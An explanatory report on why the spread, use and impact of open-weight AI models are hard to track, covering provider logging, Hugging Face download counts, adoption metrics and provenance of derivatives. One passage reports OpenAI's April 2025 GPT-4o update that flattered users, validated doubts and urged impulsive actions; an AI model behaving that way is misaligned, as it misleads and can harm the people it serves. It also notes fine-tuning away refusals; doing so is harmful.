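# Why the use of open-weight AI models is hard to track, and what that does to risk studies and the choice of interventions

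## Who can see how an open-weight model is used

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", although most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or training code. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or with hosts it chooses, and users can reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Running a model to produce output is called inference, and the owner of the machine that runs the model is usually in the best position to keep a record of it.

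OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has released models of both kinds. Its best-known open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Copying it takes a download of about 65 gigabytes. The download is that small because of quantisation, which means storing weights at lower precision so that a model runs on smaller hardware. OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. At 16 bits each, a common format, the model would fill about 234 gigabytes. The quantised model fits on one high-end graphics processor, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

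Anyone with the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to alter what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. People upload many of these altered models, called derivatives, to hubs, which are websites that host model files for download. Hugging Face (2026), a popular hub, sorts them into fine-tunes, adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model), merges of several models, and quantisations.

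### A request to a closed service

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects from people with ChatGPT accounts. This includes their name, contact details and date of birth, and for paying customers, payment information and past transactions. When a user sends a prompt, OpenAI also receives the text, any uploaded files, the device's IP address, the browser type, the country, and the date and time. The prompt and answer normally stay in the user's chat history until the user deletes them.

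OpenAI applies different terms to businesses that build on its API. By default, it keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Because the company knows which account sent a request, it can act on what it finds. Anthropic, which runs the closed model Claude, discovered use that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts that case with open-weight models, which people can run on hardware that the developer never sees.

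Operators of closed models also have incomplete records of use. OpenAI lets approved API customers keep their prompts and responses out of its abuse logs. Those customers are then responsible for policing their users, although OpenAI reserves the right to restore some retention where it suspects severe misuse. If a company builds a product on the API, OpenAI may know the company but not the person typing, and what that person does with the answer happens outside OpenAI's systems. Providers of closed models can monitor requests, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe these providers' view of actual downstream use as narrow. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

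### The path of an open-weight model

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model, pass it on and sell services built on it. OpenAI does not serve the model in ChatGPT or through its own API, and it receives none of the data that people send to self-hosted copies unless they choose to share it or go through one of its managed hosting partners. The company has a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, but the form helps only when someone comes across the content and knows, or guesses, which model produced it.

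Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers, using a method described in *Models Download Stats*, and displays totals that are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Publishers learn little from these totals. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*, James asked who was using a model his team had published. A reply on Hugging Face's behalf said that, for privacy reasons, the company does not log which user downloads which model. James wrote back that the model had a million downloads and that he had "no way of answering" people who asked how others were using it. Publishers on a costly business plan can now buy a more detailed log from Hugging Face, with one line per download request and identities removed. Publishers can also "gate" a model, which, as *Gated models* explains, requires users to share a username and email address before they get the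 files, but the resulting list covers only people who downloaded the model from that page.

Many users never go to that page. A hobbyist or a company downloads the original, quantises it further or converts it to another file format, and uploads the result under a new name. The new version has its own download count, which goes to the repackager. Nobody has to tell the original developer, and working out which model such a copy came from can itself require research.

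Most people who run an open-weight model on their own computer use a program called a local runtime, such as Ollama. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that the company may collect the app version, the number of requests and some data about model downloads, but that it does not collect prompts or responses from models that run locally. A user who copies the model to a computer without an internet connection leaves even less of a record. An organisation that self-hosts a model can log every prompt its staff enter. That log may be as detailed as anything OpenAI holds on ChatGPT users, but outsiders may never learn that it exists.

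A copy may instead go to an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access. Some customers buy this access through a router, which passes each request to one of several providers. OpenRouter, one such router, stores the length and speed of every request and uses these figures to rank models publicly. By default, it does not keep prompts, except for suspected child abuse material and on certain endpoints where it or the provider retains text to prevent abuse. Customers who let OpenRouter use their prompts and responses get a 1% discount. Each provider behind the router has its own retention rules.

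Duck.ai, a chat product from the search company DuckDuckGo, shows how little information about use may remain at the end of such a chain. Users can choose gpt-oss-120b there for free. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company removes the user's internet address and forwards the question to a provider called Tinfoil, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware whose contents Tinfoil cannot read. The answer comes back the same way. The document also says that DuckDuckGo stores no chats by default. It matches each message to a similar prompt in an open-source dataset of chatbot conversations and keeps that prompt instead of the user's words. It also takes a random sample of messages, assigns each to one of about 40 broad topics, and discards the text. For each sampled message, it keeps the topic, such as "health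 question", along with the hour, the model, the type of subscription and device platform, and the approximate country and language.

Only the user in that exchange knows why they asked the question. OpenAI has no record of the exchange. If Tinfoil got the weights from Hugging Face, then Hugging Face logged an earlier download, but one download can serve any number of users. DuckDuckGo has a similar prompt from a public dataset. If the message was in its sample, it also has a topic label with a few general details.

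| Party | What it records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests before release; reports that people send in | The developer; the public, where the developer publishes |
| Hub, such as Hugging Face | Downloads per model; contact details for gated models | Everyone for totals; the publisher for the rest |
| Repackager | Its own changes; downloads of its version | The repackager; everyone for totals |
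| Maker of a local runtime, such as Ollama | Download data, app version, request counts | The maker |
| Inference provider | Anything from full text to almost nothing, depending on its policy | The provider |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | Length and speed of each request; topics for a sample | The router; everyone for rankings |
| Product, such as DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai | Similar prompts from a public dataset; topics for a sample; overall statistics | The product's operator |
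| End user | Own prompts and answers, and what came of them | The user |

Duck.ai also offers closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have agreed to delete prompts and responses immediately, with limited exceptions, so a closed model doesn't guarantee a lasting record of its use. But the companies had to agree to give up that record, and they could refuse to renew the agreement. OpenAI had no such record to negotiate over for gpt-oss-120b.

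### Spread, use and impact

People who ask how "big" an open-weight model is may mean its spread, its use or its impact. Spread is how many copies exist, and where. Use is who runs the model, how much and for what. Impact is the effect of that use, good or bad.

A model's spread, use and impact can differ greatly. In an invented example, a phone maker installs a small open-weight model on ten million handsets for a feature that almost nobody switches on. Spread is very large, but use is close to zero. A year later, an update turns the feature on for everyone, and the model starts to summarise incoming notifications. At 20 summaries per phone per day and 50 tokens per summary (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and the usual unit for counting inference), the phones now produce ten billion tokens a day. Use is now enormous, but impact may still be slight if people glance at the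 summaries and then do what they would have done anyway. By contrast, a fraudster running a single copy on a laptop might need only a few hundred prompts to empty several bank accounts.

Each party in the chain sees at most part of one of a model's spread, use or impact. Hubs have some information about spread, and routers and inference providers have some about use. Impact mostly shows up elsewhere, for instance with police, hospitals, employers and banks, which may not know that a model was involved.

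### An update withdrawn and a model that cannot be

An operator that can see how its model is used can find and correct a fault within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

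It is less clear who noticed the problem first. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside evaluation identified it after release, whereas OpenAI's account stresses its own monitoring. If outside testing was enough to find the fault, the developer's view of use was not essential to finding it, and outsiders can test an open-weight model at least as freely as a closed one. Usage data also did not always help OpenAI. A small user trial before launch had looked good, and the company suspects that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery.

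Developers cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that other people already have. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. If someone finds a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them do so. OpenAI warned in the model card that after release it would have no way to add safeguards or revoke access if attackers altered the model. Hubs and hosts could stop offering the model, which would make it harder to get, but the copies already on other people's machines would still work.

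### The argument from missing records

Casper and colleagues, a group from universities, nonprofit organisations, companies and the UK AI Security Institute, draw a general conclusion from this situation. Because use of open-weight models is typically much less centralised, they argue, researchers often struggle to understand how far the models have spread, what people do with them and what follows. That in turn makes it harder to study risks, to weigh costs against benefits and to find effective points of intervention. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

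1. People use open-weight models in many separate places, with no common operator.
2. So no party holds a full record of a model's spread, use and impact.
3. Estimating a model's risks, and weighing them against its benefits, requires such a record.
4. Choosing where in the supply chain to intervene requires one too.

This version is stricter than the original, which is about greater difficulty rather than impossibility. The path of gpt-oss-120b supports the first two premises well, though nobody has a full record for closed models either, least of all of their impact. The last two premises are contested.

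OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b counts against the third premise, because the company estimated the model's risks before releasing it. Its staff fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse, and its safety advisers concluded that even then the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned version. This comparison bears on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Tse and colleagues recommend both kinds of test, and suggest that developers watch for abuse of comparable closed systems as an indirect sign of what happens with open ones. They concede that such signs cannot fully make up for the missing information about open models. Tests like OpenAI's can show what a skilled attacker might get out of a model, but they can hardly show how many people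 will try or how often they will succeed. Casper and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and ask for more evidence in both directions.

The objection to the fourth premise is that some interventions work wherever the copies go. A developer can filter hazardous material out of the training data or release a model in stages, and neither measure depends on knowing who will later run the model. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access through an API, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. But a regulator who has to choose between acting on hubs, inference providers or the makers of local runtimes after release does need to know how the model is used, because the effect of each choice depends on how much of the use passes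 through that point.

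## What a download count measures

Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Download counts are the only kind of data that exists for nearly every open-weight model, and journalists, companies and researchers use Hugging Face's counts to judge which models are popular. A count records requests for particular files, so how closely it follows a model's spread or use depends on who makes those requests and why.

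### How Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face sits in a repository, a folder that usually holds the weights, often in several large files, and a few small files with settings and documentation. If every file counted, one person who fetched a model in 15 pieces would add 15 downloads. To avoid this, Hugging Face chooses certain "query files" for each model and counts only requests for those. The usual query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. When a developer loads such a model with a standard software library, three things happen:

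1. The library asks Hugging Face's server for config.json.
2. The server sends the file and adds one to the model's count.
3. The library fetches the weights, which may run to hundreds of gigabytes and add nothing to the count.

Both GET and HEAD requests count as downloads. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request fetches only details about it, such as its size. Software can use a HEAD request to check whether a saved copy is still current, so a program that already has the weights may add to the count each time it starts.

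Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some libraries. For NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit, it counts every .nemo file. For models that work with Diffusers, a library for image generators, it counts requests for the main weight files as well as the library's index file, because people who run image generators often download the weights by hand. It also counts every file in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and many other local runtimes use, because each file is self-contained. A repository might offer one model in twelve GGUF versions, each quantised to a different degree. Downloading one version adds one to the count, so copying the whole repository adds twelve.

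The news article *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, from Diario TI, reports that the same basic method applied in August 2026. For datasets, but not for models, Hugging Face counts all requests from one internet address within five minutes as a single download.

A counting rule that works for most models can fail for an unusual one. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher complained that the count didn't rise when people fetched a model by direct link or through Hugging Face's Python tool. The publisher then added an unrelated dummy config.yaml, and requests for that file did count. The count can also be too high. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported 11 downloads of a private model after uploading it and only looking at its page. According to the reply, Hugging Face's hosted inference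 service was loading the model and raising the count.

Totals can also change after the fact. In June 2026, a developer recording popular models' all-time download counts daily noticed that some were falling, which a running total should never do. The thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reports that in five days Qwen3.5-4B's count fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue the team was working on. Sudden jumps are just as hard to interpret from outside. A user called llama-anon asked on one model's page whether 758 million downloads in a month meant that the counter was broken.

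*Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?* by Hugging Face researcher Yacine Jernite lists choices that change the company's download counts, including how it treats copies already saved on a user's machine, whether it later removes spam downloads, and how it handles virtual machines whose internet addresses keep changing. Jernite advises researchers to allow for this noise when they design studies and present findings.

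### Two invented cases

Suppose a firm downloads a model once, copies it to 300 of its own servers and builds it into an app with two million users. The download count rises by one, whether those people each send ten requests a day or abandon the app. The count also omits the copies on the firm's servers, so it understates the model's spread as well as its use.

Suppose a software company tests its code automatically whenever a programmer changes it. Each test starts on a blank virtual machine, downloads a small model, checks that it loads, and then deletes everything. At 500 tests a day, the company adds 15,000 downloads in 30 days. Nobody uses the model's output, so the count overstates use. It also overstates spread, because only a few copies exist at any moment.

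Anyone who compared the two models by their counts for that first month would conclude that the tested one was 15,000 times as popular. Dividing every count by a fixed number would not help, since one error raises counts and the other lowers them. Both errors also vary by model. Small models take little computing power to load in a test, so their counts are more likely to be too high. A very large model needs expensive hardware, so many people will use it through a company that downloaded it once, and its count is more likely to be too low.

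### Counting each user once a day

The most thorough attempt to remove some of this noise is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, and it uses the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which count at most one download per user per model per day. The study excludes every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which leaves 851,000 of the 1.88 million on the site. Those 851,000 had 97.6% of all downloads, about 2.2 billion.

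The daily limit reduces the invented test pipeline's 500 downloads a day to one, provided that Hugging Face recognises the machines as a single user. After a year, the pipeline still has 365 downloads, while the firm with two million customers has one. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* defends counting the same user again on later days, arguing that repeated downloads are often the best available sign of continuing use. They can be, but a test that runs every day also produces repeated downloads.

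Longpre and colleagues dealt with old test pipelines in another way. For their main results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They had noticed that models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads, and traced part of it to software that keeps downloading them automatically. Their example is OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022. vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads OPT-125M as part of its automated tests, although hardly anyone uses the model for anything else.

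This one-year window also discards real use. A company may have good reasons to keep running a three-year-old model that sorts its documents, but the window removes that model's downloads from the figures along with vLLM's. The revised version repeats the analysis with a six-month window and with no window. Under all three rules, downloads became less concentrated at first and then more concentrated again in 2025. The choice of window has more effect on which models lead, because older models such as BERT and CLIP, which people use mainly to search and classify text and images, take a visibly larger share when there is no window.

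A developer's download count also depends on who gets the credit when someone downloads a derivative. One method credits whoever uploaded it. The other follows the chain of declared parents back to the original model and credits its developer, or credits the uploader if no parent is on record. The choice matters because repackagers have come to account for a large share of downloads. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, an account called lmstudio-community, which publishes versions of other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, had 16.4% of downloads. DeepSeek had 9.6% under its own name, and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 4.6%.

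National shares can have the same problem. For those newer models, Longpre and colleagues attributed 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) attributed 41% of downloads over the past year to Chinese models. Repackaging may explain much of the difference. In Longpre and colleagues' data, unaffiliated users and international or online groups together account for 57.6% of downloads, and many of the files they upload are versions of models made elsewhere.

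### Comparing models of similar size

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) ask the narrower question of which organisations' language models people adopt. They follow about 1,500 prominent models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search). Hugging Face gave them download figures for six leading organisations from November 2023 to July 2025. Since then, they have collected the public totals daily with their own program.

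The older figures contained large, unexplained swings, so Lambert and Brand filtered them for outliers. Their threshold was 2.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of a model's daily figures. This filter catches a day with a million downloads in a series that normally has a thousand. It would miss the invented pipeline, because 500 downloads every day is a regular series.

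Lambert and Brand added new downloads without filtering out spikes from August 2025 onwards. They report that cumulative downloads rose sixfold in a year, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. The first total excludes spikes, but the increase includes seven months of unfiltered downloads, so some of the growth could come from the change of method. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the total for the same models and period as more than 3 billion. Filtering may explain that difference too, but they don't say so. Comparisons between countries at one date are safer, unless the spikes favoured one country's models. By March 2026, they put Chinese models at 1.15 billion downloads, American ones at 723 million and European ones at 163 million.

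To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m had received by t days after its release, and b is the model's size class, such as 1 to 5 billion weights. C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest count in that class, with each model measured t days after its own release. A score above 1 means that the model's count exceeds the tenth-highest. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count in its class was 500,000, so its score was 4.8. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3, which makes it exceptional among large models, even though many small ones have more downloads.

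A model's RAM score depends heavily on what its downloads are compared with. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) introduced the score in January and divided a model's downloads by the median for the ten most downloaded models in its class. Under that definition, DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text in images, scored 30 after its first week. Under the later definition, it scores 12.7 with practically the same number of downloads, about 300,000. Scores are comparable only if they use the same definition and reference models, and Lambert and Brand update the reference models every quarter.

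RAM also doesn't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by test pipelines. Lambert and Brand point out that developers may choose one small model with a new design to stand in for all models of that design in their tests. Those downloads would give the model a high score within its size class. They also acknowledge gaps in the underlying counts. Some people get models from other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Cloud companies may keep their own copies of the weights, and a large deployment may appear as a single download.

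People can also get a model's weights in other ways that its download count doesn't include. Ollama serves many models from its own library, a mirror can host copies of a repository's files, and colleagues can share the weights on a disk. No one knows how much of the total spread these routes account for, and the share probably varies by country and by model.

Lambert and Brand argue that the main trends still hold because other data on use correlate strongly with downloads. Their evidence is good for the shift from American to Chinese models. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and its share of the open-model tokens that OpenRouter handles also rose. The derivative figures are weaker evidence than the token figures because they also come from Hugging Face, and spam affected them in at least one month. Downloads match other data on use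 much less closely for individual developers. Meta was second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, but its models had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten the previous summer.

### How many times have people downloaded Qwen?

Lambert and Brand reported 942.1 million cumulative downloads for Qwen by March 2026. Five months later, Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported more than 3 billion in six months. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*, an article on a Russian technology site, compared Alibaba's claim of 3 billion with Hugging Face's own count for Qwen in 2026, which was 2.045 billion.

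| Figure | Period | What it covers | Monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 942.1 million (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | Prominent language models on Hugging Face, with spikes removed from the older data | 153.6 million in February 2026 |
| 2.045 billion (Hugging Face, via Darth Sahara) | About the first seven months of 2026 | Qwen on Hugging Face | About 290 million on average |
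| More than 3 billion (Alibaba, via Rai) | Six months to August 2026 | Not stated | About 500 million on average |

The first and last figures cover almost entirely different months, so both could be right. Qwen was also growing fast. By 23 May 2026, the 27 Qwen models on Lambert and Brand's lists of the most downloaded had about 1.3 billion downloads in total. But at February's rate, Qwen would have gained about 1.1 billion downloads in seven months, roughly half of what Hugging Face counted. Two likely explanations are that the rate climbed steeply after February and that Hugging Face included models that Lambert and Brand leave out, such as Qwen's embedding and image models.

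Hugging Face's figure of 2 billion downloads and Alibaba's 3 billion cover mostly the same period, so nearly all of the difference must come from what each company counted rather than from growth. Alibaba may have added downloads from ModelScope or from the cloud service through which it distributes Qwen to business customers. It may have included derivatives made by other people, or counted each file a person fetched as a separate download. Anyone can check the Hugging Face portion by adding up the totals for Alibaba's own repositories there, but without a breakdown from Alibaba, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

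The coverage did not indicate that the figure of 3 billion downloads needed explaining. Global Times' *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* attributed it to Hugging Face's report, and Diario TI similarly described it as a total for the months Hugging Face had analysed. Both set it beside Hugging Face's figures for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), as if one party had counted all three in the same way.

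Counts of Qwen's derivatives vary for similar reasons. In March 2026 Hugging Face found more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. By the summer, Hugging Face's stricter count had reached 151,448, according to Constellation Research, an analyst firm, while Alibaba was claiming over 300,000. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), Hugging Face's fall report, was published on 30 November. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on it, puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000.

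### A few repositories take almost all downloads

Hugging Face's summer report, from August 2026, shows that downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. The number of public models on the site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year. According to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, had 99.2% of all downloads. Those 44,000 are far too many to examine by hand but few enough for automated checks.

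The other 98.5% may still matter, because one of an obscure repository's 150 downloads could be by a firm with two million customers. A hub can see from download counts which repositories get most of its traffic, but not which models account for most of the use.

Published figures on download concentration are also not fully consistent. Hugging Face wrote in its spring report that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. This looks like a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, who took the top 200 models of each week over five years. The weekly lists changed, so they included 2,875 different models, which together accounted for the 49.6%.

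The sources disagree more widely on the number of models with at least 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 by August 2025, but the summer report's percentages work out to only about 426,000 a year later, on a site with a million more models. Lifetime totals should not shrink like that, and Longpre and colleagues should have found the lower figure because they counted each user only once a day. Possibly the internal records include requests for files that the public counter ignores. Repositories with names like "misc" and "dependencies" rank among the most downloaded in those records, and they may well have no standard config.json. Hugging Face could settle the question by publishing both counts for the same models.

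Downloads also vary greatly with model size. Among models whose size is known, those with fewer than a billion weights had 83% of all-time downloads and those with more than 100 billion had 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the summer report. In Lambert and Brand's selection, by contrast, a third of downloads went to models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Most of the small models in Hugging Face's total are probably tools for searching, sorting and labelling, which Lambert and Brand exclude. For a researcher worried about what the most capable open-weight models can do, only about 1% of the Hugging Face downloads are therefore relevant.

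Automated traffic may be growing as well. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), citing the same report, notes that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have become a direct source of requests to the site. The counter adds a download each time an agent fetches a model, whether the agent is finishing a task for someone or fetching the same model again while fixing a bug.

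### Rankings, users and places

Download counts are good enough for some comparisons. By Hugging Face's count, Qwen had almost five times as many downloads as Google's models in 2026. Google could have been ahead in meaningful downloads only if about 1.6 billion of Qwen's were empty and none of Google's were. Even a lead that large could still be misleading, because one model had 758 million downloads in a single month, more than Google and Meta had together in the whole period. A big lead is convincing only if it lasts for many months and doesn't rest on one or two models. Qwen's lead meets both conditions, since Lambert and Brand found it ahead of its main rivals combined in both December 2025 and February 2026, with downloads spread over dozens of models.

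A rise in one model's downloads over several months, under one counting rule, is evidence of growing interest, though a new test pipeline could also cause it. A trend that spans a change of rule or filter is weaker evidence. Longpre and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about what such trends mean. They used the terms "market share" and "economic power" in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they replaced these in most places with "download-based usage share" and added that they do not claim to measure deployment, revenue or what people do with the models.

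Download counts can't show how many people use a model or what they use it for. A hospital and a fraudster who load the same model send the server the same request. The public count also contains no location, and almost every published figure by country refers to where the model's developer is based. Hugging Face's servers do receive the internet addresses of the machines that make requests, and the company wrote in its spring report that people tend to use models from their own region most. But an address may belong to a VPN, or to a data centre in Virginia that serves customers in Brazil.

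A regulator considering whether to make Hugging Face remove a dangerous model could use the download count to estimate how many requests would fail the next day. Removal would immediately break a test pipeline that downloads the model for every run, but it would not affect a firm that serves two million customers from its own saved copy.

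## Telling which model a copy came from

Repackaged copies of gpt-oss-120b have their own names and download counts, so a researcher measuring how far the model has spread must find the copies and include their downloads. A developer who discovers a fault in a model must also find its copies to warn the people using them. Both need each copy's provenance, meaning the record or evidence of which model its maker started from.

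### When is it still the same model?

Suppose a company releases a language model called Heron, and four people each make something from it.

Ana compresses Heron from 16 bits per weight to 4. This changes nearly every number in the file but hardly changes the model's answers. For most purposes her version is still Heron, so its downloads belong in Heron's total, and a fault in Heron is very probably in her version too.

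Ben trains Heron further on legal contracts. Faults from the original training may well survive, so Ben needs to hear about them. If the new training makes the model invent court cases, Ben is responsible, not the company.

Chloe averages Heron's weights with those of another model, Plover. A download of the merged model could be counted as one download of each parent or as half a download of each, although nobody knows whether half of the merged model's abilities come from Heron. A fault in the merged model might come from either parent or arise from the merge itself.

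Dev asks Heron a million questions and trains a new, smaller model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The new model contains none of Heron's weights, so someone counting copies would leave it out. Someone tracing a bias or a dangerous skill would still want to include the model, because it may have picked up the trait from Heron's answers.

Whether a derivative counts as "the same model" therefore depends on why someone is asking, and researchers define it differently. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, treat a distilled model as independent of the original because its training began from its own random weights, while Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, treat the two as related. A test that finds no link between Heron and Dev's model is correct only under the first definition.

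### What uploaders declare

The simplest evidence is the uploader's own statement. A model page on Hugging Face can have a base_model label that names the parent, and a tag can show whether the new model is, for instance, a fine-tune or a quantisation. Anyone can trace a model back to its origin by following these labels from page to page.

Many uploaders don't say which model theirs was derived from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked this information. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record the derivations of heavily downloaded models for *Economies of Open Intelligence*, partly because the site's own metadata often left those derivations out.

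One missing record can hide the origin of many models. If Ben doesn't name Heron as his model's parent, and a hundred people correctly name Ben's model as the parent of theirs, the records trace all hundred models back only to Ben's. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) notes that other records, such as bias documentation, often don't last as people modify and reuse models. It also cites an earlier analysis in which only 31% of models specified a licence.

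### How long licence restrictions stay visible

Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on surveillance or military use. The weights don't contain these conditions, so people who reuse a model have to repeat them on each new model page. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often the conditions remain visible.

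Researchers collected the metadata of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. To find each model's parents, they used the base_model labels, the text of the model pages and name endings that indicate quantisation. They found 1,033,781 links between parents and children, so at most 48% of the repositories had an identified parent. Some of the rest are original models.

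To check their method, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, read 417 of the repositories. The method and GPT-5 agreed well on which models were the parents, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false links) of 94%. Agreement fell to 84.6% when the type of derivation also had to match. Where GPT-5 found no parent, the method agreed only 68.9% of the time, so the family trees probably contain some false links.

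A rule-based program then searched the licences for ethical restrictions. On a test set of 200 licences, 96% of those it flagged had such restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them. Xu and colleagues found 1,916 models with such restrictions at the top of a family tree. These had 133,812 descendants within ten steps. Each step is one act of reuse, such as a fine-tune.

Visible restrictions faded with a half-life of 1.31 steps. On a smooth curve that starts at 100%, the share of descendants that still show restrictions after h steps is

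R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

This gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public documents what kind of terms apply to a model. They counted a model as undecidable if licence information was missing for it or an ancestor, or if it merged models with conflicting terms and the documents didn't resolve the conflict. Only 38% of direct descendants were decidable. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps of descent, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than 20% of models there are decidable.

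For most models the 38% matters more than the horizon, since most descendants are only a few steps from their source. The fall at greater depth also comes partly from the definition, because one missing licence makes every later model in the line undecidable. If a random fifth of models at every step had no licence information, only about 21% (0.8⁷) of seventh-step models would have a complete record, even if nobody had dropped a restriction on purpose.

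For comparison, Xu and colleagues followed software packages on PyPI, the main library of Python code. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to pass on the same terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of the licences fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Xu and colleagues think strictness levelled off because software records its dependencies in machine-readable form. The comparison is loose because a package usually calls the code it depends on without altering it, and because the strictness of a licence is not the same as the visibility of an ethical restriction.

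They also simulated ways for a hub to fill the gaps. If models without a licence inherited their parents' terms, the horizon did not move until the hub had fixed more than half of them, because many have no ancestor with clear terms. If every model the hub fixed had to have a definite licence, the horizon moved to about 8.5 steps with half of the models fixed and about 20 with three-quarters. The simulation marked models with nothing to inherit as restrictive, which makes the record complete but not necessarily accurate.

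This evidence shows that declared provenance is already poor one step from the source, where it should be easiest to keep. It doesn't show how many people broke a licence, and a restriction may still bind a user who cannot find it.

### Reconstructing a family from weights

Weights also hold evidence of where a model came from. Fine-tuning usually moves each number only a little, so a child stays close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues used this to reconstruct family trees without any documentation. For two models u and v with L layers each, they measured the average distance between matching layers:

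d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

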